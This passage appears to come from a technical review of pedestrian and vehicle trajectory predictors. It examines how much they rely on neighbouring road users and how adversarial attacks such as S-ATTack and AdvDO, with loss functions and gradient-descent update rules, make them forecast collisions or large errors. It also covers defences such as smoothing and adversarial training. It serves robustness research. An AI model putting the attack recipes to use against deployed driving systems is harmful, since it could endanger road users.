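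Rahimi and colleagues take the small errors for neighbours with no effect as evidence that models are already fairly robust to irrelevant people. But a model that ignored everyone would also have an error close to zero for this group, because its forecast would never change and the target's simulated path hardly does. The small errors may therefore partly reflect the same underestimation. The measure also compares only the sizes of the two shifts, so a forecast that moves the right distance in the wrong direction gets a perfect score.

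The model with the most accurate forecasts, as measured by its ADE of 0.24 metres, had the largest of these errors for both direct and indirect neighbours.

These experiments also suggest that some of the forecast shifts in the driving study may have been correct. In the simulator, the target often changed course when more than two neighbours disappeared together, even though removing any one of them had no effect. Deleting every irrelevant road user at once might also change what a real driver would do. Roelofs and colleagues reduced this risk by telling labellers to count doubtful cases as relevant, but they did not expect labellers to follow chains of influence. In a queue of five cars, labellers had to mark only the one directly in front.

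People in the simulator see only those nearby within a 210-degree field of view, which Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge can produce unnatural paths. ORCA also predicts real pedestrians poorly, with an ADE of 1.28 metres on ETH/UCY compared with 0.51 for AutoBots. Although the true effects are exact for simulated people, they may differ for real ones.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, calculated a Shapley value for every road user around a target vehicle. They then compared forecasts that used all the neighbours, only those who had improved the forecast, or none. These are best-of-several ADEs in metres:

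| Model | Dataset | All neighbours | Helpful ones only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |

Jost and colleagues report that the effects of helpful and harmful neighbours nearly cancel out. This reasonably describes the nuScenes results, where removing all neighbours raised the error by only 6% to 8%. It doesn't describe the Waymo results, where removing all neighbours raised the error by at least 25% and removing only the harmful ones lowered it by less than 1%.

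Identifying the helpful neighbours requires the true future path, so a predictor in actual use could not select them this way. Selecting the neighbours that helped would also lower the error if their effects were random, and chance seems to play a large part. Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times on the same data, and the labels for which neighbours were helpful matched across the five versions barely more than random labels would.

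In tests using Roelofs and colleagues' labels, road users marked as relevant were only slightly more likely than chance to improve MTR's forecasts. Deleting the relevant road users changed MTR's error by 62% on average, compared with 13% for the irrelevant ones. For EDA, the figures were 73% and 17%. These models react much more strongly to relevant road users, but this does not reliably improve their forecasts.

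*Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (2025) also suggests that networks have difficulty learning interactions from data alone. Its model generally performed worst when it learned them this way, without hand-written rules about how two road users' paths cross. In some cases, assuming that everyone moves independently worked better than using the rules.

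Pedestrian predictors can depend heavily on neighbours if their design gives neighbours a central role. The model in *Socialality Anchors* (2026) identifies who is walking with the target and uses this grouping in its forecast. Putting all the neighbours in one group gave the worst accuracy on every part of the test data, and changing the grouping visibly changed the forecast for the same scene.

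Researchers also apply deletion to driving models that take camera images and explain their decisions in words. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a test that edits the images to remove an object the model gave as a reason for its action, then reruns the model to check whether its explanation, its planned path or both change.

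### Do the results really conflict?

Differences in the data explain part of the disagreement. Removing neighbours barely reduced Trajectron++'s accuracy on ETH/UCY but raised its error on basketball data by 36%. The design was the same, so the difference must come mainly from what the model could learn from each set of recordings. *Who Walks With You Matters* (2024) adds a little support, because among the examples it presents, its model's social features contributed most in an NBA scene.

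The model matters too, but apparently less. On basketball data, removing the neighbours raised the error of Trajectron++Edge by 57%, so giving each neighbour a separate link made the model rely on them more. On ETH/UCY, the same design change made almost no difference. On nuScenes, Trajectron++ lost no accuracy without neighbours, while the newer QEANet and LAformer lost a little.

The choice of measure may matter most. In the driving study, one deletion raised MultiPath++'s average error by 5% but changed its error in individual scenes by an average of 38%. A researcher who saw only the first figure could conclude that the deleted road users hardly mattered. For example, if deletion raises the error from 0.4 to 0.6 metres in one scene and lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4 metres in another, the average stays at 0.5 metres even though the error in each scene changed by 0.2 metres.

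Makansi and colleagues' comparison with and without neighbours reports only average errors, so it could hide changes of this kind. Their social interaction score is less prone to this problem. It averages the contribution of only the most helpful neighbour in each scene, so harmful neighbours cannot cancel out a helpful one in the same scene. A score near zero is therefore fairly good evidence that models trained on ETH/UCY gain little from neighbours.

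The studies also differ in how many people they removed. Rahimi and colleagues removed one person at a time and found that predictions changed little when that person was irrelevant. Roelofs and colleagues removed 87% of road users on average and found a large change, which shrank by more than half when they removed fewer.

The results are therefore mostly compatible. Predictors trained on the standard pedestrian benchmarks make little use of neighbours, while driving predictors use them substantially but not reliably. Neither result shows how far an attacker could shift a pedestrian forecast by deliberately choosing how to change the neighbours.

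### The limits of deletion

Deleting someone from a scene shows whether a trained model's forecast depends on that person's presence, but the edited scene may be unlike any in the training data. If 87% of the road users are missing from a busy street, a forecast may go wrong simply because the scene is unfamiliar. Roelofs and colleagues also suspect that models use parked cars to infer where the road runs, even though the models are also given a map. If so, deleting the cars removes information about the road as well as about traffic.

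As a partial remedy, they randomly dropped some stationary road users during training. For one version of MultiPath++, the average change per scene fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. Unfamiliarity may therefore explain some of the sensitivity, but most of it remained. Makansi and colleagues checked their basketball results by replacing each player with a random one from another game instead of deleting him, and reached the same conclusions.

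A comparison model that receives no information about neighbours helps to separate the effect of deleting them from other differences between scenes. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, trained predictors on less crowded Waymo scenes and tested them on the most crowded ones after deleting the irrelevant road users. The ADE of four models rose by 23% to 35%. The ADE of a simple model with no information about neighbours or the map also rose by 6%, which deletion cannot have caused. The simple model's error increased by 0.31 m, more than Wayformer's (0.21 m) or MTR's (0.29 m). At least some of the deterioration must therefore come from the crowded scenes being harder to forecast.

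Training a separate model without neighbours avoids testing a model on unfamiliar scenes. In *Three-Step Hierarchical Transformer for Multi-Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction*, a version that used only the target's path had an ADE of 1.35 and an FDE of 2.94 on JTA, a dataset of pedestrians in a video game. Including other people's paths lowered these errors to 1.02 and 2.03. The comparison shows that neighbours carry useful information in that dataset, but not how a particular trained model responds to them.

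Deletion also cannot show what would happen if a neighbour changed course. A small change of course may have a large effect on the forecast even when deletion has none. In the earlier example of max pooling, deleting the runner would not affect the woman's forecast, but he could change it by turning far enough.

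## Attacks that make a model predict collisions

Developers often cite a low collision rate as evidence that a predictor has learned how people behave around one another. Saadatnejad and colleagues tested that evidence by searching for small changes to one person's observed path that would make the predictor forecast a collision. Their attack, S-ATTack, raised the collision rates of six well-known predictors to between 59% and 90% while shifting the observed path by an average of 3 to 11 centimetres. It is less clear how much of this vulnerability comes from how the predictors handle neighbours, because a rule that ignores neighbours would also be easy to attack.

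### When the attack succeeds

In the experiments, everyone in a scene takes the target's role in turn. The attack succeeds if the perturbation R to the target's observed path stays within the budget and the new forecasts bring the target too close to someone:

‖Rₛ‖ ≤ 0.2 m at every observed step s

‖Ŷ¹ₜ − Ŷʲₜ‖ < 0.2 m for at least one neighbour j and one forecast step t

Both limits are 20 centimetres. The first restricts what the attacker may change, and the second defines a collision. Two adults whose centres are 20 centimetres apart would overlap, so a forecast in which they only brush shoulders doesn't count as a collision.

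The attacker can meet the second condition by moving the target's forecast, a neighbour's, or both.

To decide where the forecasts should meet, Saadatnejad and colleagues put the distances between the target and the neighbours in a matrix, with a row for each neighbour and a column for each of the 12 forecast steps. Suppose the woman and the oncoming man will pass 1.2 metres apart at the sixth step, while the second man stays 3 metres behind her. The matrix has 24 distances, including these (in metres):

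| | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 | Step 8 | Step 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming man | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Man behind | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The attacker needs to bring only one of the 24 below 0.2.

### Choosing where the paths should meet

Saadatnejad and colleagues compared three objectives, each of which reduces the matrix to a single number for the attacker to minimise. The simplest, which they call no-attention, is the square root of the sum of all the squared distances. Squaring makes the attacker focus on the largest distances, where a collision is least likely, although they describe the objective as giving everyone the same attention. For example, cutting a centimetre from the 6.5-metre distance at step 12 lowers the total more than five times as much as cutting a centimetre from the 1.2-metre distance at step 6.

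With hard attention, the attacker works only on the smallest distance in the matrix, here the 1.2 metres at step 6:

L = minⱼ,ₜ dⱼₜ + 0.1 · ‖R‖

The second term favours small perturbations. The attacker recalculates the smallest distance in every round, so the target can switch to another person or moment as the forecasts change. But the closest pair isn't always the easiest to bring together. The network may respond much more strongly to changes that steer the woman towards the man behind her, even though he is farther away.

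Soft attention therefore lets the attacker spread the effort at first and settle on an aim during the search:

L = Σⱼ,ₜ wⱼₜ · tanh(dⱼₜ) + 0.1 · ‖R‖ − 0.5 · ‖W‖

W is the matrix of weights wⱼₜ, which start equal, are never negative and always add up to 1. The attacker updates them together with R, so weight moves towards pairs that are getting closer. Because tanh flattens at large distances, a centimetre cut from the 1.2-metre distance counts about 31 times as much as one cut from the 3-metre distance when the weights are equal. The last term rewards concentrated weights, and near the end of a successful search almost all the weight is on one neighbour at one step.

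The search itself is a form of projected gradient descent, with R clipped to the budget on both sides:

R ← clip(R − α · ∇L, −0.2, 0.2)

This update rule, which matches Saadatnejad and colleagues' workshop paper, is a better basis for reimplementing the attack than the pseudocode in the full paper. The pseudocode adds the gradient, which would drive people apart, and clips only from above, so a shift of minus 50 centimetres would not be clipped. Clipping each coordinate separately also lets a point move up to 28 centimetres diagonally, slightly more than the definition of success permits.

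### Collision rates before and after

These are the results with soft attention. The average shift is the mean distance that the attacker moved each observed position:

| Predictor | Before attack | After attack | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social LSTM | 7.8% | 89.8% | 0.031 m |
| Social Attention | 9.4% | 86.4% | 0.057 m |
| Social GAN | 13.9% | 85.0% | 0.034 m |
| D-Pool | 7.3% | 88.0% | 0.042 m |
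| Social-STGCNN | 16.3% | 59.1% | 0.11 m |
| PECNet | 15.0% | 64.9% | 0.071 m |

The first four predictors used the TrajNet++ versions of their scenes, with nine observed positions. Social-STGCNN used its developers' own version of ETH/UCY, and PECNet used the Stanford Drone Dataset. Social-STGCNN had the lowest collision rate after the attack and needed the largest shifts, but the different data make it hard to say whether its design is more robust.

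In one scene illustrated by Saadatnejad and colleagues, an average shift of only 9 millimetres made Social LSTM predict a collision, while Social Attention and D-Pool needed about 3 centimetres. They note that almost all the predictors responded by moving the predicted paths away from the collision, but not far enough to avoid it.

The choice of objective made a large difference. These are the results for D-Pool, with random noise for comparison:

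| Change to the observed path | Collision rate | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 17.6% | 0.199 m |
| No attention | 44.7% | 0.179 m |
| Hard attention | 84.8% | 0.041 m |
| Soft attention | 88.0% | 0.042 m |

Almost all the improvement came from focusing the attack on one pair of people at one moment, and letting the attacker learn the weights added only 3 percentage points. The no-attention result also shows that testing a defence against an attack with a poor objective can overstate its robustness, since such an attack would have made D-Pool look about twice as robust as it is.

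### The last observed position

The attack tended to make its largest changes near the end of the observed path. To find out why, Saadatnejad and colleagues added random noise of up to 20 centimetres to one observed position at a time. Noise in the last position changed the forecasts most, and the researchers conclude that the predictors depend too heavily on that position.

The constant velocity model, which repeats the target's last step, shows how such dependence amplifies a small change. Schöller and colleagues warn that their model is sensitive to measurement noise because it does no filtering. If an attacker moves the last observed position by d, the starting point moves by d and every later step also grows by d. The forecast k steps ahead therefore moves by:

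d + k · d = (k + 1) · d

A shift of 3 centimetres becomes 21 centimetres at step 6 and 39 at step 12. The attacker can nearly double the effect by also moving the second-to-last position 3 centimetres in the opposite direction. The shift at step k is then (2k + 1) · d, or 75 centimetres at step 12.

A neural predictor does not have to rely mainly on the last step, but training encourages it to, because the last step is the most informative part of the input in ordinary recordings. In Schöller and colleagues' tests, a recurrent network forecast about as accurately from the last step alone as from the whole observed path.

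One possible defence is to estimate velocity over more steps. If the rule used the woman's last four steps instead of one, a 3-centimetre shift of her last position would move the end of the forecast by 12 centimetres instead of 39. Similarly, Saadatnejad and colleagues tried smoothing the observed paths, which lowered D-Pool's attacked collision rate from 88.0% to 61.6%. The rate rose to 72.0% when the attack took the smoothing into account. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can spread the change over several positions, so that less of it averages out. In the four-step example, moving the two positions that determine the woman's velocity 3 centimetres in opposite directions would shift the end of the forecast by 21 centimetres.

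The fairer test of smoothing uses an attacker who knows how the defence works. Smoothing still helped in that test, but D-Pool forecast a collision in 72.0% of cases.

### Transfer between predictors

A shared dependence on the last position would also help explain why perturbations work on models they were not made for. Saadatnejad and colleagues computed perturbations on each of four neural predictors and tried them on the others and on the social force model. These are the resulting collision rates:

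| Made for | Tested on Social LSTM | Tested on Social Attention | Tested on Social GAN | Tested on D-Pool | Tested on social force model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social LSTM | 89.8% | 53.0% | 40.8% | 88.4% | 0.69% |
| Social Attention | 82.7% | 86.4% | 59.7% | 81.3% | 0.70% |
| Social GAN | 85.1% | 57.8% | 85.0% | 55.6% | 1.30% |
| D-Pool | 68.3% | 70.0% | 84.1% | 88.0% | 0.60% |

Perturbations made for one neural predictor can also work on another. In the weakest case, perturbations made for Social LSTM caused Social GAN to predict collisions 40.8% of the time. They worked as well on D-Pool as perturbations made for D-Pool itself. An attacker without access to a car's predictor could therefore try building the attack on a published one.

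A perturbation that transfers to other models may need to be larger than one used in a direct attack. In the one example that Saadatnejad and colleagues illustrate, a perturbation made for D-Pool also caused Social LSTM and Social Attention to predict collisions, but its average shift was 15 centimetres, more than three times the average in the direct attack on D-Pool.

They offer two possible reasons for the shared weakness: the networks have no built-in rule against collisions, and their limited training data leaves many possible inputs unexplored. The first explanation fits the near-immunity of the social force model, whose repulsion keeps forecast paths apart whatever the observed paths look like.

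That protection is limited because the test counts only collisions between forecast paths. The social force model's forecasts can avoid one another and still be wrong, as the TrajNet++ results showed. A perturbation could therefore send a forecast in the wrong direction without making the forecast paths collide.

### How much of the failure is social?

Saadatnejad and colleagues present the attack as a test of social understanding, but in the invented scene with the woman and the oncoming man, it could work just as well against the constant velocity model, which has no information about neighbours. To bring the two forecasts within 20 centimetres of each other at the sixth step, the attacker has to move the woman's forecast about 1 metre sideways, which requires moving her last observed position by 1/7 of a metre, or about 14 centimetres. Averaged over her nine observed positions, that shift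 is 1.6 centimetres, less than the average for any of the six networks.

In real test scenes, people often pass at other distances. The example still shows that a small average shift is weak evidence of a flaw in how a network handles neighbours. The average also understates the size of an attack on the last position, because the other eight positions hardly have to move.

All six networks that Saadatnejad and colleagues attacked model interactions between pedestrians, so the results don't show whether interaction modules make the attack easier, make it harder or have no effect. Attacking an LSTM without pooling on the same scenes and comparing collision rates would answer this.

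Some evidence suggests that the interaction modules do respond. In one experiment, Saadatnejad and colleagues froze the neighbours' forecasts while computing the perturbation, so the attack aimed at where the neighbours would have been without it. Once the forecasts were unfrozen, the neighbours moved out of the way and the attack failed. The ordinary attack had succeeded in the same scene, so success there depended on anticipating the neighbours' response. They conclude that the predictors have limited social understanding, which is fair for that scene. But they show only this one case, and a success rate for frozen-neighbour attacks over the whole test set would be much more informative.

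In another of their examples, the failure is clearly social. After the attacker altered the target's path, the model predicted that one neighbour would swerve to avoid the target and run into a second neighbour. The constant velocity model could not make this mistake, because its forecast for one person never depends on another's path. S-ATTack ignores collisions between two neighbours, so the reported rates exclude these cases.

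The vulnerability therefore seems to have two parts. The first is that forecasts depend on the last position, so an attacker can shift them a long way with a small change, even without any interaction between people. The second, which is social, is that the networks don't reliably keep forecasts apart once they are close. S-ATTack is strong evidence that learned avoidance breaks down under small changes to the input, but much weaker evidence that the networks misinterpret the movements of neighbouring pedestrians.

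### Adversarial training of D-Pool

Saadatnejad and colleagues also used the attack to improve a predictor. They continued training D-Pool on a mixture of ordinary scenes and scenes altered by S-ATTack, with a budget of 3 centimetres per position. For comparison, they trained another copy with random noise. These are the results on the TrajNet++ test set, with errors in metres:

| Version | ADE | FDE | Collisions, no attack | Collisions, attacked |
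|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original D-Pool | 0.57 | 1.23 | 7.3% | 37.3% |
| Trained with noise | 0.57 | 1.23 | 7.5% | 36.1% |
| Trained with S-ATTack | 0.60 | 1.28 | 6.5% | 14.7% |

Adversarial training cut the collision rate under attack by about 60%, while noise made almost no difference. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy, increasing ADE by 3 centimetres and FDE by 5 centimetres. Saadatnejad and colleagues compare this with the trade-off between accuracy and robustness that other researchers had found in image classifiers.

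The collision rate without an attack also fell, from 7.3% to 6.5%. They think the network learned something about avoiding people from the attacked examples. They may be right, since training with noise brought no such improvement, but a difference of 0.8 percentage points should be checked with several training runs.

The larger improvement, under attack, has an explanation that depends less on social behavior. If training keeps the recorded future as the correct answer for a slightly altered path, the network learns to give less weight to small changes in the last step. This alone would lower the collision rate under attack, even if the network were no better at avoiding people. Repeating the noise test on the retrained model, with noise added to one observed position at a time, would show whether it relies less on the last position.

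The attacked rates in this experiment are for the 3-centimetre budget, which is why the original D-Pool reached 37.3% rather than the 88.0% of the main experiment. The retrained version faced the same kind of attack and the same budget it had trained on, so its 14.7% rate is weak evidence of how it would hold up against 20-centimetre changes or an attacker with a different goal. That rate is also still twice the original model's rate without an attack.

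### Objections to the attack

The perturbed paths may not be realistic, because S-ATTack limits how far each position moves but not speed or acceleration. A person could manage a single 20-centimetre sidestep in the 0.4 seconds between positions, since it adds only half a metre per second of sideways speed. But the limit also allows a path that alternates between 20 centimetres left and 20 centimetres right of the original line, which nobody would walk by accident.

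If the woman actually sidesteps, her future path may change too. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) points out that a driver who approaches a junction differently may no longer be able to make the original turn, so a forecast that rules out the turn could be correct. Similarly, if a pedestrian steps to the left, a forecast that drifts left may be reasonable. Later attacks add limits on motion to deal with such cases.

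Timing is also a problem for anyone carrying out the attack on foot. The attacker computes all the changes together after seeing everyone's complete observed path, but a walker would have to make the first changes before knowing what the neighbours would do. S-ATTack is therefore better suited to an attacker who can alter the tracker's data than to one who walks in front of the camera.

A second objection is that the predictors already forecast collisions in 7% to 16% of cases without any attack. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, found the same problem in newer designs, with collision rates on undisturbed inputs of 8.8% for AutoBots and 10.1% for EqMotion, a 2023 model. They counted collisions with neighbours' true paths, so these figures are not comparable with those for S-ATTack.

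However, existing collisions account for little of the attack's success. Assuming the cases that collided before the attack still count as collisions afterwards, S-ATTack caused a new collision in 89% of the cases where Social LSTM had none, and in 51% of such cases for Social-STGCNN, which had the highest original collision rate. The high original rates matter more as evidence that the networks had not fully learned to avoid collisions, even on ordinary inputs.

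The most serious objection to treating these attacks as a safety risk is that the two pedestrians will almost certainly walk past each other whatever the model predicts. The experiments also include no car or robot that acts on the prediction. A falsely predicted collision might make a robot stop or take a detour unnecessarily, or it might have no effect if the two people are nowhere near the robot's path.

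Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues call such a forecast a false positive, and they study the reverse error, in which the forecast misses a collision that is about to happen. With a pedestrian, this would mean forecasting that someone will stay on the kerb when they are about to step in front of a car. S-ATTack does not search for such cases, so its collision rates do not measure how often they could occur.

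These objections are strongest against the view that S-ATTack is a realistic threat to a driverless car. Saadatnejad and colleagues mainly propose it as a way to find a predictor's failures and train better predictors, which doesn't require perturbations that are easy to carry out on a street. The missing comparison with a predictor that has no interaction module is a bigger problem because it affects what the test measures.

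### Tests on newer predictors

Nobody appears to have repeated S-ATTack on a pedestrian predictor from 2025 or 2026. The newest model in the original experiments dates from 2020, so it is unknown how often the diffusion models and large transformers that now lead the benchmarks would predict collisions under attack.

The closest later experiment, from the same group, aimed to increase prediction error rather than make the model predict collisions. In the supplement to *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), Bahari and colleagues used projected gradient descent to attack EqMotion on part of TrajNet++. They limited the perturbation as a whole to 0.1 metres, so moving a single position by that distance would reach the limit. The attack raised the model's FDE from 1.12 to 1.73 metres.

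An increase of 61 centimetres is large for such a small change, but the constant velocity model would do worse. If the attacker split the same budget between the last two positions in the most damaging way, the end of a straight-line forecast would move by 1.77 metres. EqMotion was therefore about a third as sensitive, judging by the perturbations this attack found, though a stronger attack might find worse ones.

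In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) attacked three models' predictions of vehicle trajectories, using recordings from German roundabouts and budgets of 0.25 to 1 metre. With the largest budget, the best-of-6 ADE rose from 1.74 to 2.32 metres for ADAPT, from 1.65 to about 14.5 metres for AutoBots, and from 1.36 to about 10.3 metres for Wayformer. The researchers conclude that ADAPT's design seems more robust, and that an attacker may not need access to the model a vehicle uses.

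AutoBots' error, however, was between 14.47 and 14.50 metres for every budget, whichever of the three predictors the perturbations were made for. This is odd because an optimised attack should do more damage with a larger budget, and should usually do the most damage to the model it was made for. Something common to all the altered recordings, such as the way the attack smooths the paths, may have caused much of the error. Running the same processing without the attack would show how much of the error comes from the processing.

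Research published in 2026 has pursued other goals. Li and colleagues' DTP-Attack is designed to increase errors and produce false intentions in vehicle forecasts. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) study pedestrian predictors in *TrajRS*, but they seek guarantees against perturbations rather than new ways to cause collisions.

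## Attacks with realistic motion or limited access to the model

S-ATTack limits how far each observed position may move, but it doesn't require the altered path to be one a person could follow, and it needs the predictor's gradients. Other attacks restrict themselves to realistic motion, work without gradients, or both. They were tested on driving data, so the results are for vehicle forecasts, usually with one car as the attacker. In these tests, realistic limits on motion greatly reduced the damage, but hiding the gradients gave little protection.

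### Errors in a chosen direction

Zhang and colleagues let the attack move each observed position of the attacking car by at most 1 metre, and they require the car's speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration to stay within three standard deviations of the dataset's averages. If a perturbation R breaks any of these limits, the attack shrinks it to θR, where θ is the largest number between 0 and 1 for which θR satisfies them all. For example, if shifts of up to 80 centimetres require too much acceleration, θ might be 0.5, which halves every shift.

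Within these limits, projected gradient descent (PGD) maximises one of six errors: ADE, FDE, or the average error to the left, right, front or rear. Across three predictors and three driving datasets, ADE rose by 167% on average, and 62% of attacks caused an average deviation of more than 1.85 metres, half the width of a lane. On the Apolloscape dataset, ADE rose by 239% with the 1-metre budget and by 86% with S-ATTack's budget of 20 centimetres.

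A planner receives a new forecast every fraction of a second, so a single bad one may do little harm. A sustained attack is harder because the same altered path has to distort several forecasts in a row. On Apolloscape, Zhang and colleagues raised ADE by 239% when they attacked a single forecast, but by 142% when they attacked three seconds of consecutive forecasts. The share of deviations above 1.85 metres fell from 54% to 22%.

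They also repeated the attack after removing half or all of the other road users. The error under attack hardly changed, so the added error came mainly from the target's own path. This fits the suspicion that much of S-ATTack's success has little to do with neighbours, although this experiment used cars rather than pedestrians.

On Apolloscape, the most accurate predictor, Trajectron++, was less robust than FQA, a simpler recurrent network. The attack raised Trajectron++'s ADE from 1.31 to 7.11 metres and FQA's from 2.37 to 5.64. Zhang and colleagues explain that FQA relies mainly on the last two observed positions, so changing the others has little effect. Dependence on the last position seemed to weaken the pedestrian predictors, but it may also leave an attacker with fewer useful positions to change.

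### Smoothing and detection

The attacked cars changed their acceleration unusually often, and Zhang and colleagues based their defences on this pattern. They added random perturbations to the training data, smoothed the observed paths, or smoothed only the paths that a detector flagged because their acceleration varied too much. The attacker knew about each defence and took it into account. These are the average changes in error on Apolloscape:

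| Defence | Error under attack | Error without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random perturbations and smoothing, from training onwards | −26% | +11% |
| Smoothing every path, in use only | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing flagged paths, in use only | −12% | +6% |

The detector caught 88% of attacked paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones. In the lane-change example, the training-time defence reduced the false leftward movement from 1.27 to 0.91 metres and the driverless car's braking from 12 to 6 metres per second squared. The defence helped, but the car still braked for a lane change that never happened.

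### Attacking through the controls

Limits based on a dataset's statistics can be too loose. Cao and colleagues point out that the highest acceleration in the nuScenes driving data is over 20 metres per second squared, about twice what a top sports car can manage. The positions are recorded half a second apart, which is too coarse to estimate acceleration reliably. Their attack, AdvDO, therefore first reconstructs a smooth path of closely spaced points through the recorded positions, then alters the car's controls instead of its positions.

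AdvDO uses the kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front and one rear wheel. The controls are the acceleration a and the curvature κ, which is 1 divided by the turning radius. At each time step of length Δt, the model updates the speed v, the heading θ and the position (x, y):

v ← v + a · Δt

θ ← θ + v · κ · Δt

x ← x + v · cos θ · Δt

y ← y + v · sin θ · Δt

A car travelling at 10 metres per second on a curve with a 50-metre radius (κ = 0.02) turns by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, each second. Every step of this calculation is differentiable, so the attacker can backpropagate the forecast error through the path to the controls and adjust them by PGD.

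The attack loss also penalises coming close to other vehicles, straying more than about a metre from the original path and exceeding a real car's limits. In a master's thesis, *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, Jeroen Hagenus (2024) notes that the penalty for straying sets no absolute limit, so some altered paths could still end far from the original.

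Cao and colleagues compared AdvDO with Zhang and colleagues' attack, once with its original limits and once with limits taken from real vehicles. These are the ADEs in metres on nuScenes:

| Predictor | No attack | Zhang and colleagues' attack | Same attack, corrected limits | AdvDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 3.81 |
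| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 3.58 |

Under realistic motion limits, the older attack had almost no effect, but AdvDO found paths a car could drive that raised the error by 70% to 85%. A developer who tested only the older attack could have wrongly concluded that the predictors were safe. When an attack fails under motion limits, the reason may be that its search method is poor.

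The car's state at the moment of the forecast matters a great deal here too. When AdvDO was restricted to altering earlier states, AgentFormer's ADE (with a map) rose to 2.23 metres, compared with 3.39 metres without the restriction.

### Does joint modelling make a predictor easier to attack?

Cao and colleagues suggest that modelling motion and social relations together can make a predictor more vulnerable. AgentFormer models them together with a transformer in which one vehicle's state can directly affect another's at a later moment. Trajectron++ summarises each path over time and handles interaction in a separate graph network. The attack disturbed AgentFormer's forecast for the attacking car more than Trajectron++'s, and the researchers think this may be because of AgentFormer's direct links.

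Their results give this only limited support. In the versions with a map, AdvDO raised ADE more for AgentFormer (85%) than for Trajectron++ (70%), but it raised FDE more for Trajectron++ (109%) than for AgentFormer (51%). The two predictors also differ in many other ways, so a better test would be to train the same network once with joint attention and once with separate modules.

The attack affected other road users' forecasts much less than the attacker's own. The ADE of other road users' forecasts was 2.03 metres for AgentFormer and 1.98 for Trajectron++, not far above the 1.83 and 1.88 metres for the map versions without an attack. This small effect is reassuring, but AdvDO's objective was to increase forecast error in general. An attacker who aimed only at another vehicle's forecast might do more damage to it.

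### Effects on the car's driving

Cao and colleagues connected the attacked predictor to two planners to see whether bad forecasts lead to bad driving. The rule-based planner keeps to the centre of the lane. The other planner uses model predictive control, optimising a short stretch of driving at a time, and can leave the lane to avoid an obstacle.

When the car followed one six-second plan without revising it, the attack caused collisions in 26 of 150 scenes with the rule-based planner and 10 with the more flexible one. Replanning every half second reduced these to 12 and 7. However, the more flexible planner drove off the road in 43 scenes without replanning and 23 with it.

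These counts show that realistic changes to one car's path can affect safety. They may overstate the number of crashes, though, because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not brake or swerve as real drivers might. The comparison also shows how much the consequences of a bad forecast depend on the planner.

### Adversarial training for vehicle predictors

Cao and colleagues retrained AgentFormer on paths altered by AdvDO, which reduced its ADE under the same attack from 3.39 to 2.54 metres. Training on paths from Zhang and colleagues' attack reduced it only to 2.81 metres, so the realistic examples were more useful for training. However, training on them raised the miss rate (the share of forecasts that are off by more than a set distance) from 28% to 35% when there was no attack. It also did not help against Zhang and colleagues' weaker attack, under which ADE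 rose from 2.34 to 2.42 metres.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) reduced the loss of accuracy with a more elaborate method in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*. They identify two reasons why ordinary adversarial training works poorly on predictors that make several forecasts. First, these predictors use random numbers, which make the gradients unreliable, so the attacks found during training are weak. Second, the altered inputs keep changing as the network learns, which may cause the network to ignore the observed path.

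Their method, RobustTraj, replaces the random numbers with their most likely value when it computes an attack. It then trains on three terms at once:

L = L_pred(X + R, Y*) + L_pred(X, Y*) + 0.1 · ‖h(X + R) − h(X)‖

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the attacked path and the second is the loss on the original path. The third penalises any difference between the features, h, that the network computes from the two. RobustTraj also adds artificial training paths generated with the bicycle model. These are the best-of-five ADEs in metres on nuScenes, with a budget of 1 metre:

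| Training method | AgentFormer, no attack | AgentFormer, attacked | Social GAN, no attack | Social GAN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 | 8.57 | 4.80 | 20.15 |
| Zhang and colleagues' augmentation and smoothing | 2.13 | 6.62 | 5.61 | 16.14 |
| Standard adversarial training | 2.56 | 6.81 | 6.55 | 14.63 |
| RobustTraj | 1.95 | 2.86 | 5.07 | 6.94 |

RobustTraj cut the error under attack by about two thirds for both predictors and raised the error without an attack by only about 5%. In a planner test with AgentFormer, attacks caused 10 collisions after ordinary training and none after training with RobustTraj. Including Social GAN is encouraging for pedestrian work because it was designed to predict how people move, though here it forecast traffic.

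However, the attack in the table limits only how far each position moves. Some of the damage it does must come from paths that no car could drive, so the two-thirds reduction does not show how well RobustTraj would resist an attack like AdvDO. The evaluation also relied on gradients. Repeating it with a gradient-free attack would show whether the training had merely made the gradients less useful.

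### Training against more than one kind of attack

Trajectory prediction is a regression task, so adversarial training has no class labels to use. *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds some. It divides the network's internal summary of a vehicle into three parts: its time gap to the vehicle in front, its direction (left, right or straight on), and everything else. For vehicles whose time gap or direction is clear from the recording, training also requires the network to identify these correctly under attack. The method is semi-supervised because it learns from vehicles with and without such labels.

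These are the ADEs in metres on three driving datasets, with a budget of 1 metre. Each cell gives the error without an attack and then the error under one:

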